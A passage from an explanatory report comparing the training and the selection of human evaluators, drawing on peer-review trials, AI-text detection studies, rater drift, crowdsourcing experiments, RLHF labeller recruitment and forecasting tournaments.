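| Major errors found in the second paper (of 9) | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Major errors found in the third paper (of 9) | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |
| Quality of second review (1 to 5) | 2.56 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Recommended rejecting the second paper | 76% | 84% | 92% |

Trained reviewers found up to one more major error in the second paper than untrained reviewers did, though they still missed about two-thirds of the major errors. Editors scored their reviews only slightly higher, by less than the 0.4 points the researchers had decided in advance would matter to an editor. By the third paper, the trained groups' advantage in finding errors had shrunk and was no longer significant.

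A modest benefit of training probably lasted. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of ten randomised trials, reports one trial in which trained reviewers found 3.25 of 9 errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7, a difference of 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.90). These figures appear to come from the third paper, with the two trained groups combined. Across all ten trials, Cochrane concludes that training may do little or nothing for the quality of reviews, but it has low confidence in most of the evidence.

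The home-exercise group still rejected the third paper more often, by 91% to 74%. This could reflect better judgement or just greater harshness, because all three papers deserved rejection. The extra errors the group found in the second paper suggest that its members did learn something, but the researchers would have needed to include a sound paper to measure how much of the change was harshness.

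In the trial by Schroter and colleagues, control-group members who reviewed a third paper improved their quality scores by 0.17 without any training. Without a control group, a similar gain among trained reviewers could have been mistaken for an effect of training. Dropouts could also have raised the average number of errors found even if no reviewer improved, since reviewers who quit after the first paper had found fewer errors in it (2.11) than those who continued (2.67).

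The reviewers were poor judges of what they would gain from training. About four in five of those who trained expected their reviews to get better, so asking trainees whether they found the programme useful would have made it look very successful.

A longer course may do more. Rohmann, Wülk and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course on review quality*, studied 80 doctoral students in an 18-week course with 12 hours of lectures and 12 hours of workshops. The students worked in groups of about four, each with an experienced mentor, and reviewed four papers that the BMJ was then considering. Two editors scored each student's individual reviews without knowing whether they were written before or after the course. The average score rose from 3.47 to 3.83 out of 5, or half a standard deviation. Of the 78 students who finished, 46 improved,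 18 stayed the same and 14 got worse.

The course had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from something other than the training, as the BMJ trial's untrained reviewers illustrate. Rohmann and colleagues argue that this is unlikely over four and a half months, partly because students who had reviewed more papers before the course didn't start with higher scores. If that is right, it suggests that reviewing papers without instruction had taught the students little.

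### Learning to recognise AI writing

Some people become very good judges without taking a course. Research on whether people can recognise AI-written text offers an example. Recognising such text is useful to suppliers that forbid contractors to use AI.

Early attempts to teach evaluators to tell human text from machine text failed. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) tested evaluators on text by people and by GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Untrained evaluators couldn't tell them apart. The researchers then tried three kinds of training. Showing people examples increased recall, the share of target texts they correctly identified, but didn't significantly improve accuracy across all the types of text. One would expect this if training had mainly moved people's threshold for labelling a text as a target.

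Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, had much better results with people who already had experience. They hired nine freelancers to judge articles, half written by journalists and half by AI models under the same headlines. Four never used language models or used them only for things other than writing, and the other five often used them for writing or editing.

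| | Little experience of AI writing | Frequent use of AI for writing |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles identified | 57% | 93% |
| Human articles wrongly called AI | 52% | 4% |
| Sensitivity (d′, calculated from these averages) | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 4.39 |

The experienced group differed in sensitivity, not just in threshold. The majority vote of its five members misclassified only one of 300 articles over five rounds, even though some of the AI articles came from a model instructed to avoid the giveaways they had listed. The inexperienced group did little better than chance but was nearly as confident as the experienced group.

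None of the nine received training or feedback from the researchers, but the experienced ones had probably got something similar from their work. Someone who edits a chatbot's drafts every day reads thousands of sentences knowing that a machine wrote them, and can compare them with their own writing. The study doesn't prove that this experience caused the skill, since people who are already good at judging prose may be more likely to take such jobs.

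The skill could also fail suddenly when the model changed. One of the five identified 87% of the articles by OpenAI's GPT-4o in the first round, but only 17% of those by the company's newer o1-pro, which used more contractions and slang. The same person identified none of the articles from the version meant to sound human. This annotator had come to treat informality as a sign of a human author. Another, who relied heavily on a list of typical AI words, did worse on text from Anthropic's Claude, where different words were common.

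The other three stayed reliable, and the group's majority vote stayed accurate because its members looked for different clues. One noticed that AI models kept naming people Emily or Sarah, another noticed how natural the quotations sounded, and a third considered whether the article had a reason to exist. Russell and colleagues suggest teaching each of them the others' clues. That might improve each member's judgement, but if all five came to rely on the same clues, one new model could fool them all.

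### When can feedback teach?

Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied how firefighters and other experienced people make decisions, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) on two conditions for trusting experts' intuitions. The situation must contain regular clues to the right answer, and people must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those clues. A chess player meets both conditions, while someone who picks individual shares meets neither very well, however long they have been doing it. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, which fits the confident beginners in the AI-writing study.

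Some evaluation work, such as checking citations, meets both conditions. Invented citations tend to share features, such as a plausible title attributed to a journal that never published it, and a search can show within minutes whether a citation is real. An evaluator who checks 50 citations in an afternoon and sees the results can learn to recognize suspicious ones.

Judging whether medical advice would harm someone is harder to learn. The clues may predict harm consistently, but the evaluator never hears what happened to the person who followed the advice. The evaluator has to learn from a doctor's opinion instead, and so can learn at most to judge as well as that doctor. Forecasters have an advantage because they eventually find out whether they were right.

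Feedback can do harm when reasonable people differ. In the earlier example where 70% of people prefer answer A, a careful evaluator and a careful expert disagree 42% of the time. If a trainer treats the expert's choice as correct, the evaluator will be told they are wrong each time they disagree, for no reason they could learn from. They may invent rules to explain the expert's choices, perhaps that the expert likes bullet points. A trainer can avoid this by having evaluators practise only on comparisons where several experts agree, or by telling them what share of experts chose each answer.

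The developer may still want all evaluators to follow a house style on questions of taste. Training can achieve that too, because the style guide provides regular clues to learn from. But evaluators then learn what the developer wants, which may not be what users prefer.

The clues can also change after people have learned them. Each new model makes different mistakes, so evaluators who learned to spot the old model's errors may gain false confidence. This is one reason to keep testing people after the course ends.

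### Rater drift

Another reason is that evaluators' standards can change over time. Exam boards and medical schools have studied this rater drift closely because it can decide whether a student passes.

Drift is hard to prove, since falling marks might mean that examiners have become harsher or that the later students are worse. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, addressed this problem in a practical exam for medical students. They had examiners mark recorded performances in between the live ones. Some examiners saw a given recording early in their session and others late. On a scale from 6 to 27, recordings averaged 19.9 when seen early and 18.6 when seen late. The same recordings were marked early and late, so the examiners must have become stricter.

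These examiners had marked recordings and compared their scores at a session several months earlier, much as in frame-of-reference training. The session evidently didn't keep their standard fixed for the length of one exam. However, the live scores in the same exam showed no overall trend, so an ordinary check of the marks would not have revealed the change.

The direction of drift is hard to predict. Yeates and colleagues describe one earlier exam in which scores rose by 0.88% with each station and another in which they fell by 0.14%. Drift is also not always large enough to matter. Measurement Inc., a company that scores school tests, reports a study in which essay raters became stricter on some traits and more lenient on others. The total effect on a student's result was less than one point on scales that spanned more than 400 points.

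Quality can also decline over the years. *Peer Review*, a guide for reviewers, describes a 14-year study at a medical journal in which most reviewers' quality scores fell. Possible reasons included competing demands on their time and editors who had come to expect more. Callaham (2007) is more optimistic in *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers*, saying that good reviewers generally stay good but a modest proportion deteriorate. He recommends checking each reviewer's ratings about once a year and giving feedback to those who are doing poorly.

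A programme that judges AI answers would need to check its evaluators far more often, since each may judge thousands of cases a year. It could copy the medical exam's design by giving the same gold items to half the evaluators on Monday and the other half on Friday. If Friday's group flags more of both the harmful and the harmless items, the team's threshold for flagging probably drops during the week. A short session on the original worked examples may be enough to reset it.

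The manager also has to decide in advance how much change is too much. *Rater Performance Standards for Classroom Observation Instruments*, which is about people who score teachers' lessons, criticises programmes for measuring and correcting raters without first defining how accurate they need to be. A pass mark on a certification test is a poor substitute for that definition. An evaluator whose score drops from 80% to 76%, for example, might still be accurate enough if three people judge each answer, but not if one person's verdict blocks a release.

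### Teaching and testing with different items

All these rechecks use up gold items, and so does teaching. Once a trainer has explained why an answer is harmful, the item no longer tests judgement, because the evaluator may remember that the answer is harmful without having understood why.

Suppose a final test has 20 items, eight of which the trainer explained during the course. An evaluator whose judgement is still only 70% accurate will get those eight right from memory and about 8.4 of the other 12. The expected score is 16.4 out of 20, or 82%, so the programme would report a gain of 12 percentage points even though the evaluator is no better at judging new cases.

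Keeping items secret prevents this, but then no one learns from them. The usual way out is to keep separate banks of items. The seven posts that Budak and colleagues explained to their participants, for instance, were not among the 30 they used for the test. A programme with 400 gold items might divide them like this:

| Bank | Items | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | 150 | Evaluators see the expert's judgement and the reasons |
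| Hidden checks | 200 | Evaluators meet them among ordinary work and aren't told which they were |
| Sealed | 50 | Evaluators see them only when the manager measures what the programme has achieved |

If each evaluator gets ten hidden items a week, the second bank lasts 20 weeks without repeats. Items also become less useful when evaluators discuss them with each other. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* notes that exposure can change how test items behave, so an old item may look easier even if the evaluators haven't improved. The manager can move used items to the practice bank, where answers aren't secret, and pay experts to write replacements. Writing ten new items a week, at half an hour each, would take an expert five hours, whether the team has 40 or 400 evaluators.

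A trainer can also teach from a hidden item without revealing it. If an evaluator missed an invented citation in a hidden item, the trainer can say, "you accepted several answers this month without checking their sources", and then explain a similar case from the practice bank. The hidden item stays usable for other people.

When the tests draw on separate banks, one bank may be harder than another. If the final test is five points easier than the first, the average score will rise by five points even if nobody has improved. To correct for this, the manager can allocate items to banks at random and split the sealed bank into two halves, A and B. Half of the evaluators take A before the course and B after it, and the others take them in the opposite order. Any difference in difficulty between the halves then cancels out in the average.

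The sealed bank should also contain a few kinds of flaw that the course never mentioned. An evaluator who has learned to look up citations will do well on new answers with invented citations, but the developer also needs to know whether that evaluator would notice when an answer misrepresents a real study.

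## Which route did better when both were tried?

With sealed gold items, a researcher could train one group of evaluators, filter another, and test both on the same new cases. Few have done this, and the closest study is about how sentences relate to each other.

Scholman, Pyatkin and colleagues (2022), in *Design Choices in Crowdsourcing Discourse Relation Annotations*, asked people on Prolific to identify the unstated link between neighbouring sentences. In "The path was icy. Maria fell", for example, the first sentence gives the cause of the second. Using their scheme of 36 types of link normally takes trained linguists, so they turned it into two simpler tasks. In the connective task, people insert a linking phrase such as "as a result" and then pick from a list that narrows down its meaning. In the question task, people turn one sentence into a question that starts with a phrase such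 as "Despite what" and that the other sentence answers. The researchers then converted each response into a type of link.

They prepared people in three ways:

- The untrained group did the work straight away.
- The selected and trained group first had to match the experts on more than 30% of the items in a recruitment task. They then did two training sessions of 20 items each, with an immediate explanation whenever they gave an unexpected answer.
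- The selected-only group had to do well on a recruitment task, have studied at university, and say that they wanted more work of this kind.

All three groups labelled the same Wikipedia text about influenza. For each item, the researchers compared each group's most common label with the experts' label. The last row shows the selected-only group after the researchers removed three poor performers from each task.

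| Group | Connective task: people | Matches with experts | Kappa | Question task: people | Matches with experts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10 | 45% | 0.27 | 10 | 18% | 0.18 |
| Selected and trained | 10 | 73% | 0.61 | 10 | 64% | 0.47 |
| Selected only | 19 | 68% | 0.41 | 9 | 41% | 0.28 |
| Selected only, poor performers removed | 16 | 77% | 0.58 | 6 | 55% | 0.45 |

The trained group did best by kappa on both tasks. Scholman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that selection alone can produce annotations of similar quality at much lower cost, if managers select annotators strictly and keep monitoring quality. This conclusion depends on the last row of the table.

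### Was selection alone really as good?

The researchers removed six people who had matched the experts on less than 40% of the items in the influenza text, then recalculated kappa on the same text, so part of the improvement may be regression to the mean. The percentages in the table all fit a text with 22 items. On a text that long, if 19 equally good people each had a 50% chance of matching the experts on each item, about three would score below 40% by bad luck alone. The selected people's scores ranged from 16% to 78%, wider than luck would produce, so some of those removed probably were weak.

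The trained group also had weak members, some of whom matched the experts on as few as 20% of items in some texts. The researchers didn't remove them before the comparison. A fair test would apply the same removal rule to both groups and measure the result on a different text.

The name "selected only" is also not quite accurate, because that group's recruitment task was the second of the two training sessions, with its explanations included. In the connective task, people's agreement with the experts rose from 57% in the first half of that session to 64% in the second. In the question task, it rose from 43% to 46%. The second half may have been easier, but Scholman and colleagues also describe the session as containing some implicit training. In effect, they compared a lenient filter followed by two training sessions with a stricter filter that included one.

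The groups were small and took part at different times, and nobody assigned people to them at random. With 22 items, the difference between 73% and 68% on the connective task is a single item. The gap in kappa is larger (0.61 against 0.41), probably because the selected group's answers were more concentrated on a few common labels, which increases the agreement expected by chance. On the question task the gap was five items, so training may have mattered more there.

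Another comparison better isolates the effect of training. Half of the trained group labelled a text about Lagos for their recruitment task and a blog post after training, and the other half labelled the two in the opposite order.

| Text and task | Kappa before training | Kappa after training |
|---|---|---|
| Lagos, connective task | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Blog post, connective task | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Lagos, question task | 0.42 | 0.51 |
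| Blog post, question task | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Training made little difference on the connective task but seems to have helped on the question task. These were the last texts people labelled, so some of the benefit may already have worn off. Selection probably explains part of the trained group's large lead over the untrained one, since people who did worst on the recruitment task also tended to do worse later.

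### Why the trained group cost more

Scholman and colleagues estimate that ten usable annotators cost £160.48 with training and £36 with selection alone. The number of people at each stage of the training programme, with both tasks combined, helps explain the difference:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Recruitment task | 88 |
| Invited to training | 67 |
| First training session | 48 |
| Second training session | 43 |
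| First text of real work | 26 |
| Fifth text of real work | 19 |

Far more people left the programme than failed to learn the work. In total, 46 dropped out and 23 lost their place because of poor work, but 21 of the 88 were never invited to training, so it seems only about two failed after that point. Those who stayed did very well in training, with a kappa of 0.97 on the connective task and 0.85 on the question task, although half of the training items were deliberately clear examples.

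Each person who finished training had earned £9.98, and some also got a £2 bonus, before producing any usable work. Training ten people would have cost £100 to £120 if none had left. The other £40 to £60 of the estimate mostly covers replacing people who left. Replacing them also took time, because each new person had to start with the recruitment task. The training route took about 205 hours to get a batch of people to their first finished text, and the selection route took about 2% of that time.

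Some of these departures were avoidable. At first the researchers paid the bonus as soon as people finished training, and many then left. Later they paid it only after people had completed all the real work. They also note that Prolific is designed for short studies, and that freelancers on a site such as Upwork are more likely to stay for a long project but cost more.

The £36 estimate is too low for the question task. Nine of its 30 recruits passed selection, and only six remained after the removals. At that rate, a manager would have to test 50 people to end up with ten, which would cost £94 at £1.88 each. For the connective task, where 16 of 30 remained, £36 is about right.

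The extra cost of training also matters less on a large project. Ten people each labelling 100 texts at £1.88 per text would earn £1,880 in total, so an extra £124 for training would add less than 7%. But if trained people keep leaving at the rate they did here, the manager has to keep paying for training.

### Experiments that combined the two

Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert ran a larger controlled experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, published in 2015 as *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data on Amazon Mechanical Turk*. The tasks called for subjective judgement and varied in difficulty. The researchers screened workers for the mental abilities the tasks needed and taught them basic techniques for labelling consistently. They also tried changing the process instead of the people, for example with a payment rule that rewards answers more common than people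 had predicted. Screening and training worked better than no intervention, and could raise accuracy beyond what the payment rule achieved. This supports spending money on screening or training workers before designing incentives.

In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to four ways of writing multiple-choice questions about a passage. The aim was to write questions that people could answer but language models of the time couldn't. This task is closer to writing rubrics or test prompts than to rating answers.

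One group wrote questions, and another also had to explain what made each one difficult. The other two groups took a tutorial and then wrote questions in three trial rounds. After each round they received feedback, and only the top 80% went on to the next. Experts graded every round for one of these groups. For the other, experts graded only the first round, and the best crowdworkers graded the rest.

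The table shows how much better people did than two models, RoBERTa and UnifiedQA, on questions where everyone who checked them agreed on the answer.

| Group | People's lead over RoBERTa | People's lead over UnifiedQA | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | 7.0 points | 2.9 points | $1.75 |
| Writing with explanations | 5.5 points | 2.9 points | $2.00 |
| Training and selection, mostly by crowdworkers | 9.7 points | 1.4 points | $5.00 |
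| Training and selection by experts | 13.9 points | 6.7 points | $3.76 |

Training and selection by experts roughly doubled the lead. The trial can't separate the effect of training from that of selection, since only a fifth of those who finished the tutorial reached the final round. But both groups in the last two rows had lessons, feedback and cuts, and differed mainly in who did the grading. The experts agreed with each other fairly well (an alpha of 0.65) and the crowdworkers much less (0.33). The crowd-graded group's questions also gained most in difficulty after the one round that experts had graded. Unreliable grading gives people poor advice and leads a programme to keep the wrong people.

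Asking people to assess their own work was no substitute for feedback. Of 100 sampled explanations, 48 were copies or near-copies of others, and nearly all of those 48 were trivial.

The expert route has some drawbacks too. It produced fewer questions that everybody answered the same way (58% of those checked by ten people, against 71% for writing only), so some of the extra difficulty may have been ambiguity. Across all the questions checked by ten people, the lead over UnifiedQA was about the same as for writing only. Each person who reached the final round had spent six or seven hours in training and been paid about $120 for it. Including the experts' time raises the cost to $4.23 a question, though a question cost only $1.75 after training.

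Nangia and colleagues used a simpler method for the people who checked the finished questions by answering them. Candidates had to get three out of five sample questions right, and 60% did. Expert-labelled questions then made up a tenth of the checkers' work, with a bonus for right answers, and the researchers removed the seven people who fell below 50%. Answering a question about a passage requires little special knowledge, so a filter may well have been enough.

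Roit, Klein and colleagues (2019), in *Controlled Crowdsourcing for High-Quality QA-SRL Annotation*, had people write questions and answers about who did what to whom in a sentence. They gave a first batch of work to a large crowd and invited people who had done reasonably well to read short guidelines and complete two practice rounds. After each round, the researchers emailed the trainees about their mistakes and omissions. They trained 30 people and kept 11.

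The researchers compared the result with facts that untrained crowdworkers had recorded earlier. Precision is the share of recorded facts that are correct, and recall is the share of the facts in the sentence that someone recorded.

| | Untrained crowd | Selected and trained |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 86.4% | 88.0% |
| Recall | 70.5% | 95.5% |
| Pay per verb | about 51 cents | 54.2 cents |

Recall improved a lot, but Roit and colleagues also changed the task. In the earlier project, one person wrote the questions for each verb and others could only check them. In the new one, two people wrote questions independently and a third merged them. If one untrained person finds 70.5% of the facts and two such people miss facts independently, together they would find 1 − 0.295² = 91%. Real people tend to miss the same difficult facts, so the true figure would be lower. Still, much of the gain could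 have come from the second writer, without any selection or training.

The training took two hours of each trainee's time and half an hour of a trainer's. That comes to about five and a half hours of trainee time and nearly an hour and a half of trainer time for each of the 11 people kept. A later project, *QA-Align* (2021), used the same method to select and train new workers, and found that their work matched the quality reported earlier. The programme therefore seems repeatable, though it's unclear which part of it matters most.

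None of these three projects tested the two routes separately and found one clearly better. By contrast, Budak and colleagues randomly assigned who got practice and dropped no one for poor work, so their smaller gains are easier to credit to teaching.

### How early AI developers prepared evaluators

AI developers rarely publish experiments on their evaluators, but some describe how they recruited them and how often the evaluators agreed with each other. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019), OpenAI researchers left most of the work to Scale AI, which hid benchmark items among the ordinary ones and tracked each freelancer's performance on them. Two labellers choosing the best of four summaries of online posts agreed 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. The researchers warned that in a short project, finding good workers could easily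 cost more than the labels, though a developer could spread the cost by using the same workers again.

OpenAI's next summarisation project involved much more teaching. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) hired people through Upwork and two labelling companies and paid them to practise on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, the labellers immediately learned which summary the researchers had preferred and why. They could later ask questions in a chat room, attend office hours, and discuss disagreements with the researchers on video calls.

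The project also filtered labellers. To be kept on, they had to reach a minimum speed and level of agreement with the researchers, who dismissed the lowest performers as the work went on. The project combined filtering with training, but it included far more explanation than most contractors now describe.

OpenAI's next major project put more emphasis on screening. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) used a screening test to choose the people who produced their training data, then gave them an introduction to the project, detailed instructions and a chat room for questions. They also hired a second group from the same suppliers, without giving them the test, to find out whether the resulting model would please people who hadn't produced its training data.

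*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used crowdworkers whom Anthropic selected mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. Anthropic guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also be good at judging which answers were helpful or harmless. It didn't filter anyone for agreement with its researchers, and measured that agreement only afterwards.

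| Project | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labellers with researchers | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labellers with each other | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened labellers with each other | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened labellers with each other | 77.3% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* | Crowdworkers with researchers | about 63% |

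People in the unscreened group agreed with each other more often than people in the screened group, and the gap was larger than the stated margins of error (1.5 and 1.3 points). So the screening test evidently wasn't needed for high agreement. It may still have selected for other things that matter, including values the researchers wanted evaluators to hold. Higher agreement can also come from sharing a simple rule of thumb. The two groups worked on different parts of the project, so one group may have had answers that were harder to compare.

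The summarisation researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Their labellers already agreed with them at least as often, so teaching the labellers the researchers' preferences was unlikely to raise agreement much. Close calls between similar summaries probably limited agreement.

Anthropic's 63% is clearly lower, given that guessing would produce about 50%. One would expect this if writing interesting messages is only weakly related to judging answers well. But open conversations are also harder to compare than summaries of a single post. Nobody tried both recruitment methods on the same conversations, so the 14-point gap between the two projects can't be attributed to recruitment alone.

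### Clearer criteria

Some projects increased agreement by changing the instructions. *BeaverTails* (2023), a collection of judgements about whether AI answers are harmful, used 70 full-time workers who had to pass a test before getting a contract. They still disagreed with the researchers about what made an answer harmless, including whether it had to be correct and how an assistant should discuss subjects such as gun control.

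The researchers decided their criteria were too simple and redefined them. Agreement in their quality checks then rose by about 15%. The team that managed the workers also collected the workers' questions and discussed them with the researchers almost daily for two months. A stricter entry test wouldn't have solved the problem, because the researchers hadn't yet made clear what they wanted.

A strict test with easy items mostly measures attention, so people who pass it can still disagree a lot. For *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, researchers screened 50 native English speakers on Prolific who had a degree and an approval rating above 99%. They gave them ten comparisons with an obvious winner, required at least nine correct answers, and recruited 16 people. In the real comparisons, these 16 agreed with each other about 60% to 74% of the time, depending on the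 type of task.

### Filtering the judgements too

The chip company NVIDIA has published unusually detailed accounts of how it collects ratings of AI answers. For the first version of its data, *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 people took an introductory course that ended with a test on 35 answers. In the real work that followed, only one person rated each answer.

The second version, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), used about 1,000 people and at least three ratings per answer. Agreement was poor at first, so the researchers and their supplier, Scale AI, clarified how the guidelines applied to unusual cases. They also added two more people when the first three disagreed strongly, and kept the three ratings closest together. Scale had at least two people review each rating, and removed the work of people it didn't trust or who often disagreed with others. Finally, the researchers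 dropped the roughly 10% of answers on which people still disagreed strongly.

| Quality rated | Kappa at first | After the changes | After dropping disputed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

By the end, they had discarded about half the ratings. Some of the rise in kappa probably reflects better judgement, because clearer guidelines remove misunderstandings. But some of it comes from how they chose which ratings to keep. Suppose five people choose between answers A and B by tossing coins. At least three will always make the same choice, so a researcher who keeps the three most similar choices will get perfect agreement and a kappa of 1. The effect in HelpSteer2 was much weaker, because the scale had five points and only about a fifth of the answers got five ratings. Still, the final kappa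 measures agreement only among the ratings they kept, so it can't show how good the evaluators were.

Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on each version of the data, starting from the same language model, and tested how often each one gave the better of two answers the higher score. Accuracy rose from 66% with the first version to 89% with the second. The answers in the second version also came from stronger AI models, so the improvement can't be credited to the ratings alone.

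NVIDIA expanded the approach in 2025. For *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), two suppliers recruited more than 7,000 people from over 80 countries to write comments on AI answers. People who judged code or scientific answers needed relevant qualifications, such as a related degree or experience as a software engineer. The companion collection, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), contains 40,476 comparisons judged by more than 6,400 people. The researchers again kept the three closest judgements and dropped comparisons with large disagreements, and the resulting kappa is 0.89. They attribute this figure to strict recruitment, the removal of underperforming people and the removal of outlying judgements, which are all forms of filtering.

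Individual training is hard to justify for such a large group. With three judgements per comparison, the published data contain only about 19 judgements per person. Testing everyone on 20 gold items would roughly double the work and still give an unreliable measure of each person's skill. A day of training would make even less sense. It's much cheaper to ask for a degree, collect several judgements on each comparison, and discard the outliers.

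The risk is that the odd one out is right, like the evaluator in the earlier example who looked up the citations. *HelpSteer3* reports that outliers tended to be wrong in a check of some early comments, as when one person called an answer slightly helpful and four others thought it perfect. This is reasonable evidence for the rule on ordinary answers, but weaker evidence for it in safety work, where a flaw that four people overlook may be the one the developer most needs to find.

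A developer that leaves recruitment to suppliers may also not know what evaluators have been taught, as it would if it had trained them itself. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, people working through Scale often called one answer clearly better, while those working through another supplier, Translated, more often called it only slightly better. The researchers suggest that Scale may have trained people, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements, or that Translated's tasks, which were in languages other than English, may have been easier, leaving less difference between the answers.

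### A smaller group with a tutorial

In *Help Me Write a Story* (Rashkin, Clark and colleagues, 2025), 64 people judged comments that language models had made on short stories. The Google DeepMind researchers found that annotators needed training for this task, so they first gave them a tutorial with detailed instructions and examples. The annotators then had to pass a quiz on three stories that experts had already judged. A quiz that short can identify people who misunderstood the instructions but can't reliably rank the rest.

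After each batch of work, the researchers therefore checked how often each person agreed with the others, how long they spent on each story, and how much that time varied. If someone's figures were unusual, a researcher graded some of their work by hand. The researchers removed about 360 judgements, or 6% of the total, from people who failed these checks and had others redo them.

This is safer than automatically discarding every outlier, because a researcher who reads the outlier's work may find that they noticed a problem others missed. It takes more time, but it was manageable for a team whose members judged an average of 90 comments each.

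Even with a tutorial, a quiz and regular checks, agreement depended heavily on the question. The annotators almost always agreed on whether a comment praised the story or suggested changes (an alpha of 0.95). They agreed fairly well on whether it was specific to that story (0.61), but much less on whether following it would fix the story's biggest problem (0.33). When a model had called a story perfect, they hardly agreed on whether that was true (0.15). Rashkin and colleagues think this last question is naturally ambiguous, because people differ on when a story is good enough. More training might bring the annotators' answers closer, but only by teaching them one view of what makes a story good.

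## What do forecasting and expert elicitation show?

Forecasters find out whether they were right, because the event they predicted either happens or doesn't, whereas annotators who judge whether a story is good enough may never find out. Researchers can therefore measure how much training improves forecasters' judgement and how much selecting the best forecasters helps. The Good Judgment Project measured both in one programme.

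### Training, teams and the top 2%

The project was one of five university teams in a tournament that began in 2011. The sponsor, IARPA, funds research for American intelligence services and wanted accurate probabilities for world events. The project produced the best forecasts in both of the first two years. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiments the team ran during the tournament.

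Volunteers needed a university degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests. They then gave probabilities for events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before January 2012, and could revise them until each question closed. Over the two years, 199 questions closed. Everyone who answered at least 25 questions a year received a fixed payment, regardless of accuracy.

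The researchers randomly assigned people to receive training or none, and to work alone or in a team. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. Team members shared news and criticised each other's reasoning on a website. After the first year, the researchers put the top 2%, 60 people whom they called superforecasters, into five teams of 12.

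The table shows average Brier scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question's life. This version of the score runs from 0 to 2, so someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. The last column converts each second-year score into the probability a person would have to assign to the correct answer on every question to get that score.

| Group | Year 1 | Year 2 | Equivalent probability, Year 2 |
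|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.40 | 0.39 | 56% |
| Alone, trained | 0.36 | 0.36 | 58% |
| Team, untrained | 0.33 | 0.32 | 60% |
| Team, trained | 0.30 | 0.28 | 63% |
| Superforecasters | – | 0.19 | 69% |

Working in a team helped about twice as much as training. The middle weeks were also when second-year training helped the teams most. In the first week, trained teams scored slightly worse than untrained ones (0.40 against 0.38), and in the last week both scored 0.16. But when Mellers and colleagues compared scores over the whole time each question was open, trained people were more accurate in both years.

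Trained people were less overconfident and also had better resolution, meaning their forecasts better separated events that happened from events that didn't. The gain in resolution suggests they hadn't just become more cautious. Resolution is closer to an evaluator's sensitivity than to their threshold, so this is better evidence of improved judgement than the civility experiments gave.

The researchers identified the superforecasters by scoring their forecasts, and didn't need to dismiss anyone or wait for weaker forecasters to leave. Only 7% of participants dropped out during the first year and 3% during the second. More left between the two years. Returnees made up 86% of the 1,648 people who started the second year, which is about 1,400 of the original 2,246. But the researchers chose the top 2% on their first-year scores, so those departures didn't affect who was selected.

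It might be hard to keep so many people in a contractor pool. The forecasters were volunteers who had already sat through two hours of tests, and they answered an average of 48 questions in the first year, nearly twice as many as the payment required. Still, the project shows that a manager can identify excellent judges without high turnover, if there is a good record of who was right.

### An hour of training, four years running

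*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) covers four years of the training experiment. The researchers revised the lessons each year but always designed them to take an hour or less.

| Year | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% to 11% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The first year has two figures because the researchers tested two kinds of training. The paper's text reverses the two groups' scores for the fourth year, but its tables consistently show the trained group ahead.

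Forecasters' scores differ little from one another, so these seemingly small improvements put trained people ahead by about 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations of individual scores. The gain of 0.4 assumed in the earlier comparison of filtering and training is within this range.

The true effect of training may be somewhat smaller, because Chang and colleagues left out everyone who answered 30 questions or fewer in a year. If training put off some of the less committed people, the trained group would look better than it should. This is possible, since Mellers and colleagues found that trained people attempted fewer questions in the first year.

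Experience alone didn't help. In the second year, untrained people who had taken part before scored 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers. In the third, untrained veterans scored 0.36 and untrained newcomers 0.33. The veterans could see their own scores and ranks, and in the first year untrained people made an average of 87 forecasts each. People chose whether to come back, so the comparison isn't randomised, but it gives little support to the idea that evaluators will improve just by doing the job for long enough.

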